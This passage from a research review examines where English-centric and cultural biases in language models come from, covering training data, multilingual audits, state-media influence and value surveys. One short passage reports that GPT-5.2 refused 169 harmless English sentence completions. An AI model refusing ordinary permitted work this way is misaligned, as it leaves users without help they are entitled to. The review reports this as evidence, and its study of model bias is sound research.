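The experiment doesn't fully support the title's conclusion. Comparing a base model with a chat model can show that a lean appeared during post-training, but not whether it came from human ratings, example answers or another model's output, all of which are also data.

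Other work attributes more of the bias to pretraining. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) examined eight post-training checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B and found that the parts of the network associated with social bias changed very little. Yet CROQ shows that the same model's choice of countries changed completely over post-training. The two results are about different biases, but together they suggest that a model's outputs can change a great deal while its internal patterns stay mostly the same.

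*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used a better design to separate the causes of cognitive biases. It used two base models and two instruction datasets to test whether a bias depended on the base model or the dataset. It also measured how much the results varied between training runs that differed only by chance. None of the studies above did the same for national leanings.

### Which part of post-training sets a model's stance

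In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did the training themselves so they could follow a model's opinions step by step. They fine-tuned each of four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models in separate runs on WildChat and Alpaca. WildChat contains real conversations between users and chatbots, and they used only the English ones. Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and answers.

At regular intervals, each model answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported, opposed or was neutral toward the topic. For each stance $s$, the drift between two points in training is

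$$M_s = v_{t'}(s) - v_t(s)$$

where $v_t(s)$ is the average probability of that stance at step $t$.

Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and most of that change came in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 but that of a supportive answer by 0.15. The datasets have the same leanings, although neither is meant to teach opinions about immigration. About 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67 percent of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

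Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training with two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They conclude that it changed the models' stances little, because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in style and seldom in opinion. Some of their figures are less clear-cut. With one training method, support on climate change rose by 0.27, more than the 0.15 they treat as a meaningful effect of Alpaca.

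A more direct test supported their explanation. They built 9,453 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair supporting a position and the other opposing it. When they trained the Llama model with DPO to prefer the supportive answers, its support on immigration rose by 0.53. Preference training can therefore change a model's opinions considerably if the answers in each pair take opposing positions. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that penalizes large departures from the starting model, had almost no effect with the same pairs.

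This suggests looking for the source of English-centric framing first in the example answers used in SFT. English ratings would matter mainly where annotators had to choose between answers with different frames. But both fine-tuning datasets were in English, and the study measured stances rather than framing, so it can't show whether an American way of presenting immigration would carry over into Korean.

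### How much culture the training data contains

SFT data may shape what models say, so it is useful to know what the data contains. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami et al., 2026) used the language model Command A to tag 5.6 million samples from ten datasets for cultural content, subject and place. Cultural content included facts about a culture, social norms, preferences, stereotypes, and things like local food and holidays.

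| Stage | Dataset | Samples tagged | With cultural content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| SFT | Dolci Instruct | 1.51 million | 12.1% |
| Alignment (preference data) | UltraFeedback | 61,900 | 17.9% |
| Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 110,000 | 0.8% |

Sahu and colleagues call this a funnel and describe a consistent decline from stage to stage, but the alignment set has a higher overall share of cultural samples than the SFT set. Its share is lower in seven of the 11 subject areas, including law, social science, and the humanities and arts. The overall share is still higher because 42 percent of the SFT samples are about mathematics, which has little cultural content, compared with 4 percent of the alignment samples. If the SFT set had the same mix of subjects as the alignment set, about 20 percent of it would be cultural.

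The mix of subjects also explains much of the drop from pretraining to SFT. Reweighting the pretraining sample to match the subjects in the SFT set would lower its cultural share from 65 to about 35 percent. The rest of the drop, from 35 to 12 percent, occurs within subjects. In the humanities and arts, for example, the share falls from 88 to 49 percent.

Some of that remaining drop may come from how the researchers sampled and tagged the data. They tagged whole documents from the pretraining corpus but only the prompts in the post-training data. A web page has much more room to mention a local holiday than a one-line request does, and a model also learns from the answers, which the researchers didn't tag. The pretraining sample gave equal weight to every language except English, so 65 percent is not the cultural share of the whole corpus. The researchers also left separate collections of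 code and tool use out of the SFT sample, which makes its cultural share look higher than it is and the drop look smaller.

The tags are uncertain. The researchers compared them with human judgments using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For cultural content, agreement between the tagger and the majority of annotators ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi, and was 0.27 in English. The human annotators also agreed with each other only modestly, at 0.24 to 0.57. A difference as large as the one between 65 and 12 percent is probably real despite this much noise, but the one between 12 and 18 percent might not be.

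The place tags were more reliable in most languages, and they may explain the CROQ results. Among the cultural samples in CulturaX that mention a place, 78 percent of the German ones are about Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and 73 percent of the Amharic ones are about Ethiopia. In English, the United States leads with only 18 percent, followed by India with 8 percent. A model that reproduced these associations would mostly choose local countries in German and Amharic and spread its choices more widely in English, which is roughly what the eight models did. This suggests that the local preference comes from pretraining, although the models' actual training corpora may differ from CulturaX.

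### Does more cultural data help?

Training data can contain little cultural material without being English-centric. Mathematics problems, for example, reduce the share of cultural material but don't teach a model to name American institutions. Long training on such material could still do harm indirectly if it made the model worse at using the local knowledge it had.

Sahu and colleagues tested whether concentrating the cultural content would help. They translated 50,000 English prompts from the SFT set into 66 languages, kept the 15 percent of samples with cultural tags, and further trained an existing 3.35-billion-parameter assistant on them. Accuracy rose by only 0.2 points on a test of social norms, and it fell by 0.8 points on BLEnD, the test of everyday local knowledge, and by 5.0 points on mathematics.

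Another method worked better in some respects. The researchers fine-tuned a base model on the full dataset with the tags attached to the samples, so that the model could learn which place or kind of culture each sample concerned. Compared with the same data without tags, this raised accuracy by 8.0 points on social norms and by 6.0 points on a test of stereotypes. BLEnD accuracy still fell by 1.0 point.

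So the cultural samples in an ordinary SFT set did not add local knowledge, however the researchers used them. This is less surprising given that the multilingual material came from English prompts, so even the samples that mention culture are based on questions first written in English. The CARE data, which did raise scores, included questions that native speakers wrote about their own countries.

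### American English in the data and the models

*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* traces one narrow preference, for American over British English, through every training stage, using 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as different spellings of the same word. American forms were more common in all six pretraining corpora it covers. In the two web corpora, American spellings made up 75 and 77 percent of the matched spellings. Among the post-training datasets, the American share of all matched forms ranged from 65 percent in Dolly, a set of instructions and answers, to 90 percent in a version of WizardLM.

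To find out whether models had absorbed this preference, the researchers compared sentences that differed only in the regional form:

$$\Delta = \ell(x_{\text{British}}) - \ell(x_{\text{American}})$$

Here $\ell$ is the average negative log-probability per token, which is higher when the model assigns a sentence a lower probability. The comparison included only pairs with the same number of tokens, since British forms often take more tokens. The difference was positive in all ten models (the base and post-trained versions of five families), and in every family it was larger after post-training.

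This difference between training stages is consistent, but its cause is unclear. The overall American share in the post-training data is 76 percent, close to the share of American spellings in the web corpora. The figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give little reason to think that post-training data is much more American than the web. Perhaps post-training strengthens whatever preference is already strongest, as it may have done with countries in CROQ.

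Asking for British English only partly removed the preference. When GPT-4o answered encyclopedic questions in English, an automatic classifier labeled its text American 79 percent of the time, and 45 percent of the time when the prompt requested British English. These results concern variation within English, where a default can show up in spelling. A Turkish answer has no such marker, so the study can't show whether training also carries American content into other languages.

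### How English the pretraining is

*Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* supplies the missing figures on pretraining, estimated from 100,000 random sequences per base model.

| Source | English | Chinese | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77.7% | 16.2% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4% | 22.8% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
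| Gemma 3 | 74.9% | 3.1% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Even the Qwen models produced mostly English. Languages such as German, which have a substantial place on the web, almost disappeared.

The check against Llama 2's published figures gave a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80, which shows that the method puts languages in roughly the right order. It does not show that the estimate of 92 percent English for Llama 3.1 is accurate. If a model slightly favors the most common language in its training data when it writes freely, the method would overestimate English's share of that data.

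The paper also connects pretraining to local knowledge by comparing models of different sizes and origins on three tests of Japanese culture. Scores rise with the logarithm of the computation spent on Japanese text. Total computation, mostly spent on English, predicts them much less well. On one of the tests, Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.5 percent, and its Swallow version, after further training that included an estimated 210 billion tokens of Japanese, scored 65.5 percent. The trend explains only a little over half of the variation in scores, and Japanese was the only target language. But if the trend holds for other languages, a model pretrained on very little German or Turkish will lack local facts that fine-tuning cannot bring out, whatever language is used.

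## Audits that ask models the same question in several languages

Most widely used assistants are closed products, so outsiders can't inspect their fine-tuning data or compare their training stages. Researchers can still audit a finished model with parallel prompts, which give it the same question or task in two or more languages. Since the model stays the same, a systematic difference between the answers must come from how it handles the languages, how the researchers translated the prompts or how they scored the answers.

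### What a difference between languages means

Answers that differ between languages may just be localized, as when a model gives different emergency numbers in German and English. Matching answers can still be English-centric, since a model that gives 911 in both languages is consistent but wrong for users in Germany.

The table shows the possible outcomes when someone asks about a local Bengali custom in English and in Bangla, the Bengali language.

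| Answer in English | Answer in Bangla | Do the languages differ? | Is the Bangla answer at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Local | No | No |
| Generic or foreign | Local | Yes | No |
| Local | Generic or foreign | Yes | Yes |
| Generic or foreign | Generic or foreign | No | Yes |

A test that checks only for differences between answers in different languages gets two of the four cases wrong. Researchers looking for English-centric framing in Bangla answers need a standard for what a good Bangla answer contains. They also need to know how much answers vary when they repeat a question in the same language, because some of the difference between languages may be that same variation.

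### Bengali culture in two languages

*When English Rewrites Local Knowledge* (Hasan, Naswan and colleagues, 2026) provides such a standard. Its dataset, CulturalNB, contains 717 questions about Bengali history, religion, traditional medicine, geography, arts and customs. Its sources include books, Bangla Wikipedia, local encyclopedias, oral tradition and news. Each question has a reference answer and a supporting passage, and bilingual annotators translated all three into English without machine translation. The annotators classed 444 questions as local knowledge, 48 as contested and 225 as knowledge that extends beyond Bangladesh.

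One question asks for the name of the handmade towel, or *gamcha*, that the weavers of Jugihat make. The reference answer is "Buti Gamcha". GPT-5.4 answered "Jugihat gamcha" in both languages, which just combines two words from the question.

Nine models answered every question in both languages, once with the supporting passage and once without it. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Mistral 4 Small, then scored the answers on five measures:

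- *Cross-lingual factual consistency* is the share of questions for which the Bangla and English answers make the same factual claim.
- *Language anchor bias* is the share of local and contested questions for which the English answer takes a globally dominant view and the Bangla answer does not.
- *Global substitution rate* shows how often a model that lacks the local knowledge gives a better-known or more generic answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know.
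- *Institutional bias rate* is the share of answers whose explanation relies mainly on formal authorities, such as governments or academic works.
- *Epistemic perspective coverage* combines how many of the valid viewpoints an answer includes with how close it comes to the right share of globally dominant material.

Language anchor bias counts only cases in the second row of the table above, where the Bangla answer is fine. Without the supporting passage, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.50 under the GPT judge and from 0.19 to 0.45 under the Mistral judge. That is a problem for Bengali speakers who ask in English, but a high score doesn't mean the Bangla answers are English-centric. The consistency measure doesn't test for that either, since GPT-5.4's towel answers passed it.

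### How often Bangla answers lose the local detail

The global substitution rate is the most useful of the five measures here, because it applies to each language separately:

$$\text{GSR} = \frac{\text{questions with a gap that get a globally dominant answer}}{\text{all local and contested questions with a gap}}$$

A question has a gap if the judge decides the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. The table shows how often this happened for three models when they were not given the supporting passage.

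| Model | Bangla, GPT judge | English, GPT judge | Bangla, Mistral judge | English, Mistral judge | Bangla, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.80 | not tested |

Hasan and colleagues emphasize that English questions lead to more substitution than Bangla ones, which both judges found for all nine models. That comparison can help a Bengali speaker choose which language to ask in, but the question here is how models answer people who ask in Bangla. The relevant figures are the Bangla rates, which run from 0.21 to 0.40 under the GPT judge and from 0.52 to 0.79 under the Mistral judge. These ranges don't overlap, so the choice of judge affects the result more than the choice of model does.

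One native Bengali evaluator also scored the Bangla answers from two of the models and found more substitution than either LLM judge did. Both LLM judges rated GPT-5.4 better than Claude on this measure, while the human rated it worse. Hasan and colleagues suggest that a judge may miss failures that match its own training. The judges may also have lacked the knowledge needed to recognize substitutions. The published prompts for detecting gaps and substitutions include the question and the model's answer but not the reference answer, so a judge that hasn't learned the name "Buti Gamcha" can't tell that "Jugihat gamcha" is wrong. One evaluator isn't enough to establish the true rate, but the LLM judges' figures for Bangla are probably too low.

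Even with a perfect judge, the rate would not measure the share of Bangla answers that are English-centric. It excludes every question that the model could answer, so a rate of 0.40 doesn't mean that 40 percent of all Bangla answers failed. It also counts generic answers, such as the towel answer, which the researchers gave as an example of a globally dominant narrative even though nothing about it is American or British.

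Under the GPT judge, the supporting passages unexpectedly raised the English substitution rate in all nine models, including from 0.62 to 0.79 for Claude. In Bangla, the rate rose for five models and fell for four under each judge. Hasan and colleagues argue that if missing knowledge were the only cause, the passages would have removed most of the substitution.

The rate can't support that argument, because the passages also change which questions it covers. Suppose a model has 50 gaps and substitutes a global answer in 20 of them, a rate of 0.40. With the passages, it has 10 gaps and does so in 6. The rate rises to 0.60, although bad answers fall by more than two thirds.

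The prompts also differed from ordinary use. The instructions were in English even when the question was in Bangla, which could have pulled the answers toward English. They also told the models to answer "only from the cultural context of a Bengali community", which should have had the opposite effect. Because the prompts specified the culture, much as a question about emergency numbers might name the country, a generic answer is more likely to come from missing or inaccessible knowledge than from a wrong default about who is asking. A test for such a default would need prompts entirely in Bangla that don't mention a culture.

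The other measures also depended on the judge. Institutional bias in Bangla ranged from 0.09 to 0.20 under the GPT judge and from 0.22 to 0.53 under the Mistral judge. A high score isn't always bad, since institutional sources support just over half of the items. Which subjects appeared hardest also varied by judge. History and politics, one of the five subject areas, had Claude's highest Bangla substitution rate under the GPT judge and its lowest under the Mistral judge.

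### Answers that follow the language of the question

Most requests to an assistant don't mention a culture. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) used English conversations in WildChat to write 20 such requests for advice on topics like investing, sleep and job interviews. They translated the requests into Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese and collected ten answers per language from each of five open models.

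They then translated all the answers into English and had an LLM judge assign each one to Western, Chinese, Indian, Latin American, African or Jewish culture. The judge usually chose the culture associated with the answer's original language. This is consistent with models' tendency to name countries where the prompt's language is official.

However, the judge had to pick a culture for every answer, even a workout plan. Its instructions listed signs to look for, such as respect for hierarchy and references to religion or family, which invites stereotyped labels. The requests also weren't all culturally neutral, since one gave the price of a house in lakhs, an Indian unit of 100,000. The experiment shows that the answers changed with the language, but not that they suited local readers. For example, an answer could mention family duty often enough to be labelled Indian without helping someone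 buy a house in Delhi.

The judge also rated the quality of answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew below that of answers in English, Chinese and Portuguese. To check that the judge wasn't just marking answers down for being in Hindi, Jain and Chopra translated the Hindi answers into English and the English answers into Hindi. The answers first written in English still scored higher. They conclude that the change in cultural context affects the quality of the answer. But cultural context and quality changed together, and a model that is weaker in Hindi could give worse advice whatever its cultural content.

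For factual questions, researchers can count how often a model gives the American answer when asked in another language. In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, Kim and Kim (2025) asked five models 70 questions about "your country", such as its name or international dialing code, in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English. They call it inference bias when an answer fits the country of the query language, and model bias when it fits the country of the model's main training language. The table shows how human evaluators classified the answers of the two models trained mainly on English.

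| Model | Language of the question | American answer | Answer for the language's country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Korean | 16% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B | Chinese | 16% | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B | Japanese | 21% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | Korean | 24% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | Chinese | 19% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | Japanese | 21% | 57% |

The local answer was more common than the American one in every row, though only slightly for GPT-4 in Chinese. American answers made up about a fifth of the total. Some of these were also correct for the local country, because answers that fit both countries were counted in both columns. The wording was also odd because it treated the model as a citizen, and GPT-4 often replied that it was an AI and had no country.

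Kim and Kim also had GPT-4o score the same answers. It rated 43 percent of the answers that Bllossom, a Korean model, gave to Korean questions as fitting Korea. The human evaluators, who also accepted valid answers missing from the answer key, put the figure at 87 percent. As in CulturalNB, the choice of evaluator could double a reported figure.

### Differences without a local standard

Some audits find large differences between languages but can't show which answer, if either, is English-centric. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash complete 4,900 English sentences and their machine translations into Swahili. The sentences mentioned groups defined by traits such as race, religion, age or migration status. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each completion's tone, whether it contained a stereotype, and whether the English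 and Swahili completions meant roughly the same thing.

| Measure | GPT-5.2, English | GPT-5.2, Swahili | Gemini, English | Gemini, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions with a stereotype | 43.4% | 44.8% | 37.9% | 38.0% |
| Refusals | 169 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overall stereotype rates were almost the same, but the content differed. The paired completions had a similar meaning in 44.6 percent of cases for GPT-5.2 and 43.4 percent for Gemini. In completions about race and ethnicity, GPT-5.2 used stereotypes 39.2 percent of the time in English and 51.2 percent of the time in Swahili. Among Gemini's stereotyped completions, 19.8 percent had a neutral tone in English, compared with 40.1 percent in Swahili.

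In one example, Gemini completed a prompt about what people would think if a woman were successful. It answered in English that they would think she was bossy or difficult, and in Swahili that they would think she had perhaps been lucky or had help. Both completions are sexist, but the difference doesn't show that the Swahili one came from English sources. If anything, a model that carried over its English stereotypes unchanged would have given the same completion in both languages.

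Interpreting the low similarity also requires a comparison within one language. A sentence about what a group "is known for" has many reasonable endings, so two English paraphrases of it might also get different completions. The audit collected only one completion per prompt, at a setting that minimizes randomness, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from Swahili itself.

The prompts also contained translation errors. Native speakers found wrong tenses and unsuitable words for some groups, including Sikhs and people of mixed race. Zhang and colleagues argue that these errors make their results conservative, because awkward translations stay close to the English. But a mistranslated group name can also change what the sentence is about and create a difference that a good translation would avoid.

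In the audit, GPT-5.2 declined to complete 169 harmless English sentences, 104 of them about race or ethnicity, but none of the Swahili ones. Models typically learn to refuse in post-training. If English safety training caused these refusals, its effect did not transfer to Swahili. English supervision may affect some behaviors in every language and others only in English, so researchers can't assume that framing will transfer just because other habits do.

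Political opinions raise the same difficulty. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested 13 models on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test. This online questionnaire places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10. Native speakers translated the statements into Urdu, Punjabi, Pashto, Sindhi and Balochi, and an automatic classifier rated how strongly each model's response agreed with each statement.

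Nadeem and colleagues report that the models mostly lean toward the libertarian left and become more authoritarian in the regional languages. They link the libertarian-left lean to Western training data. They published English scores for four models. The table lists the social scores, where a higher number is more authoritarian.

| Model | English | Urdu | Punjabi | Pashto | Sindhi | Balochi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
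| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.62 | −1.18 | 0.51 | −1.13 | −0.56 | −0.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.62 | −2.92 | −0.87 | −2.00 | −2.31 | −0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | −1.18 | 0.62 | −1.18 | −1.95 | −0.97 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek Chat | −0.97 | −0.46 | 2.28 | −0.21 | 0.00 | 0.26 |

These scores don't show a general shift. The models scored as more authoritarian in the other language than in English in 11 of the 20 comparisons, less authoritarian in seven and the same in two. Only DeepSeek moved in the reported direction in all five languages, while Gemini mostly moved the other way. Most of the differences are small on a 20-point scale.

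The scores aren't very stable either. The paper has two sets of scores for the same models. GPT-4 Turbo's economic score in Balochi is −2.38 (left) in the set that includes English and 2.88 (right) in the other. That gap is larger than most of the differences between languages. The classifier's confidence was also lower outside English. For Gemini, it averaged 0.84 in English and between 0.52 and 0.58 in the Pakistani languages.

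The study also examined framing directly, which few audits do. Four models wrote roughly 440,000 headlines supporting and opposing positions on 11 topics, such as blasphemy laws and press freedom. GPT-3.5 sorted the headlines into 15 standard frames, including morality, economics, and fairness and equality. On the death penalty, for example, Claude and Gemini relied on the morality frame, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek favored the policy frame.

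This is close to framing in Entman's sense, because two headlines can take the same side and still present the issue differently. But the headlines were only in the five Pakistani languages, so the results can't show that a model used its English frames in Urdu. Without headlines from Pakistani newspapers, they also can't show which frames Urdu readers would expect. Nadeem and colleagues therefore learned more about differences between models than about English-centric framing.

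### When text in the target language sets the frame

The strongest evidence against English training data as the sole explanation comes from a study of Chinese state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX for text that closely matched news articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which was 1.64 percent of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, up to 24 percent matched. Commercial models could also complete some distinctive phrases from this material, which suggests that it was in their training data.

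Next, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on one of three kinds of Chinese text: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and from similar dates, or a random sample from the rest of CulturaX. Every version then got standard post-training in English. The researchers asked 144 questions about Chinese politics and compared the answers with those of the model without the extra pretraining.

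After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer in Chinese was more favorable to the Chinese government almost 80 percent of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favorable, but less so. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on the random sample both answered that it is. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it is not and called China a democracy.

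English post-training therefore did not remove a slant that the model had learned from Chinese text. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that English supervision overrides what a model has learned in the target language, at least for this subject and a fairly small model. The experiment can't show whether English post-training weakened the slant, because it had no Chinese post-trained version for comparison.

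Training on the scripted news also made answers in traditional Chinese and Japanese more favorable to the Chinese government, with a smaller effect in Korean. English answers were affected too. Political framing can thus cross languages, as the theory of English-centric transfer requires, but here it came from Chinese and from pretraining.

Commercial models show a pattern that fits the experiment. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, with the answers translated into a single language. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable to the government 75.3 percent of the time. For other subjects, they did so about 50 percent of the time, as expected by chance. An LLM judge also compared answers to the questions about China, and it rated the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable 84.0 percent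 of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. The pattern also held for questions that real users had asked.

Waight and colleagues looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of their language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favorably in the local language than in English. Other features of these countries could contribute to this correlation.

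So it isn't always desirable for an answer to stay close to the usual sources in its language. A Chinese answer can avoid American assumptions by repeating those of the state media, which not all Chinese readers share. The English answer isn't a neutral reference point either, since English-language news outlets cover China in their own way.

Kim and Kim also found signs that, on political subjects, a model's training can affect its answers more than the language of the question does. They asked their five models about four disputes between Korea, China and Japan, such as who owns the islets that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima. For each dispute, they wrote an open question, a true-or-false question, a choice between the two sides and a question with an instruction to judge as a historian. Human evaluators recorded which country each answer favored.

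They conclude that the language of the question matters most for facts, while the model's background matters more for disputes, especially in the Korean and Chinese models. The answers from Bllossom, a Korean model, support this only weakly. On the two disputes between Korea and Japan, 21 of its 32 answers favored Korea, but so did 17 of 32 from Qwen1.5, a Chinese model. Bllossom's Korean training may therefore explain little of its tendency to favor Korea.

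Qwen1.5's answers varied with the language of the question. On the two disputes involving China, it favored China in six of eight answers in Korean, five in Chinese, three in Japanese and none in English. These counts are weak evidence at best, because there were so few questions and only one answer to each.

### Why an audit can't name the training stage

Kim and Kim separate the effect of the query language from that of the model's training, but what they call model bias combines the effects of everything that happened before release, which an audit can't separate. Suppose a model gives a generic Bangla answer about the weavers of Jugihat. Its pretraining data may have contained too little about them, its English fine-tuning examples may have taught it to answer in general terms, or raters may have preferred familiar answers. The answer would be the same in each case.

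Comparing related models narrows the possible causes slightly. Two of the models that Jain and Chopra tested, Sarvam-m and Magistral, are fine-tuned versions of the same Mistral model. Sarvam-m, which its developers tailored to India, did better in English and Hindi, while Magistral did better in English, Chinese and Portuguese. The difference must have arisen after the two models split, but this comparison, like any comparison of training stages, can't isolate the effect of the language of the training examples.

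For closed models, even this comparison is usually impossible. GPT-5.2's English refusals look like a product of English safety training, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this by repeating the training in Swahili. Waight and colleagues could link a slant to a stage of training only because they trained open models themselves.

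## Comparisons of model outputs with local values, norms and references

To judge whether a model's answers suit local readers, researchers need to compare its output in the local language with an outside standard, such as what people in the country value, which dishes and books they mention, or what they find rude. If a model's answers in Dutch match American opinion better than Dutch opinion, for example, this is good evidence that the model defaults to a foreign perspective. But the comparison can't show which stage of training produced that default.

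### Value surveys

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) tested ten models from American, European and Chinese companies on 63 survey items. The World Values Survey supplied 39 of them, and the other 24 came from the Hofstede Values Survey Module, which grew out of a study of employees at an international company. In a typical item, the model rates how important moderation is on a scale from 1 to 5. The study paired each of 11 countries with one language, and first-language speakers corrected the translated prompts.

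The main analysis used three kinds of prompt. The first asked, in the local language, for a human's answer, without naming a country. The second, also in the local language, asked for the answer of a person from a specific country, such as a Turkish person. The third made the same request as the second, but in English.

Both the language and the stated perspective changed the answers, but neither removed a general lean toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. All ten models, including the Chinese ones, showed much the same pattern. They gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive answers on some, such as social tolerance.

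This is a foreign default for users in Egypt or Iran, but it's only loosely English-centric. The United States was the only English-speaking country in the sample, so the results can't show whether the models are closer to Britain and Australia than to Germany. *LLMs and Cultural Values* cites an earlier study that found GPT models closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that models asked to answer as a "typical person" fall among the Catholic European countries. The results all show a Western lean, but not a specifically American one.

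Naming a country brought the models' answers closer to that country's values than switching to its language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the country in an English prompt. As with the Japanese pumpkins, the models seem to have learned more about local people than their answers to questions in the local language show. But naming the country moved the answers only part of the way toward local values. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 101 questions based on the World Values Survey. Mentioning a country often changed their answers substantially, though not always toward the answers of people who live there.

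### Estimating American bias

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) asked each model, in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese, to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic and write down their replies, rather than give its own opinion. The prompt named no country, so the language was the only clue. GPT-3.5 then labeled each imagined reply as for, against or neither. If seven of ten clear replies are in favor, the model's score for that topic is 0.7.

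The researchers calculated the same score for real populations from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. A model's alignment with a country, $A$, is the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. It is high if the topics that get the most support from the model's imagined people also get the most support in that country. A regression then estimates, for each model and language,

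$$\text{US bias} = (A_{\text{US}} - A_{\text{local}}) - (A^{\text{random}}_{\text{US}} - A^{\text{random}}_{\text{local}})$$

where the second bracket is the difference that random scores would produce. "Local" means the country or countries where people speak the language natively. A positive result means that the model's answers fit American opinion better than local opinion.

The first version of the study covered three Google Gemma models and three OpenAI models. All six showed American bias in English, five in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. In Dutch, each larger Gemma model had less bias. In Danish, the three biased models included the earliest OpenAI model and the smallest Gemma model, and later versions had less bias.

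Rystrøm and colleagues included Danish and Dutch partly to separate two possible causes. They reasoned that a model's answers in these languages should match Danish and Dutch values if pretraining sets the model's values, and American values if mostly English post-training does. By this reasoning, the Dutch results look like evidence for the post-training explanation. But English-heavy pretraining should also lead to American answers, since Danish and Dutch make up a very small share of the training text. Neither explanation fits the Portuguese results well, because the same six models, with the same English training, showed no American bias in Portuguese.

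The study also tested whether models that are better at a language fit its speakers' values better. In the Gemma family, they did in all four languages. In the OpenAI family, better language skills went with better fit in English and worse fit in Dutch, with no clear relationship in Danish or Portuguese. Each family had only three models, so a single unusual one could change the result. The published version, by Rystrøm and colleagues, adds the OLMo family, whose results were also inconsistent. *MSQA* (2026) found a similar gap in factual knowledge when it tested 21 models on 1,064 questions from native sources in 11 language groups. Models with strong general performance in a language could still have much weaker knowledge of its culture.

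None of the models in the first version matched any population's opinions well. The highest alignment was about 0.4, whereas the opinions of most pairs of countries in the study correlate at 0.7 to 0.95 (on a slightly different measure). Answers in Danish that look American are therefore still a poor match for Americans' opinions, and the test has to detect a small difference between two weak correlations.

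The match was weak partly because the models contradicted themselves. When the researchers repeated a topic with different wording, a model's scores agreed less with each other than the scores of two random samples of people from one country would. More consistent models matched better, and consistency mattered more than language skills.

### Objections to surveys as tests of free text

Most users ask an assistant for advice or an explanation, not to rate the importance of moderation, so a survey score may not predict the answers they get.

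On multiple-choice questions, models sometimes favor the first option, and rewording a question or adding irrelevant text can change the answer, although at least one study found larger models fairly consistent. The preprint *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) reports that when the prompt didn't specify whose view to take, models switched between answering as a person and answering as a machine. For example, GPT-4 rated leisure time either very important or not at all important, and its explanation for the second rating was that an AI doesn't need any.

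Missing answers are another problem. When the prompt asked for a human's answer, GPT-4 gave a usable one 91 percent of the time in English but only 36 percent of the time in Persian. Across all models, the items with the fewest usable answers were about national pride and whether abortion is justifiable. An apparent difference between Iranian and American alignment could therefore come partly from which questions got usable answers.

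Even official translations of a survey question can differ in meaning. One World Values Survey item is about "having casual sex" in English, sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships in German, and sex outside marriage in Arabic. A model's answers in Arabic can be fairly compared with those of Egyptians, who answered the Arabic wording, but not with those of Americans, who answered a different question. Yet a researcher needs both comparisons to show that the model is closer to Americans than to Egyptians.

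A country's average also doesn't show how much its people disagree. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* reports that human answers to the same question vary widely, while a model prompted with a nationality tends to give nearly the same answer each time. A model could therefore match the Turkish average exactly and still represent few people in Turkey.

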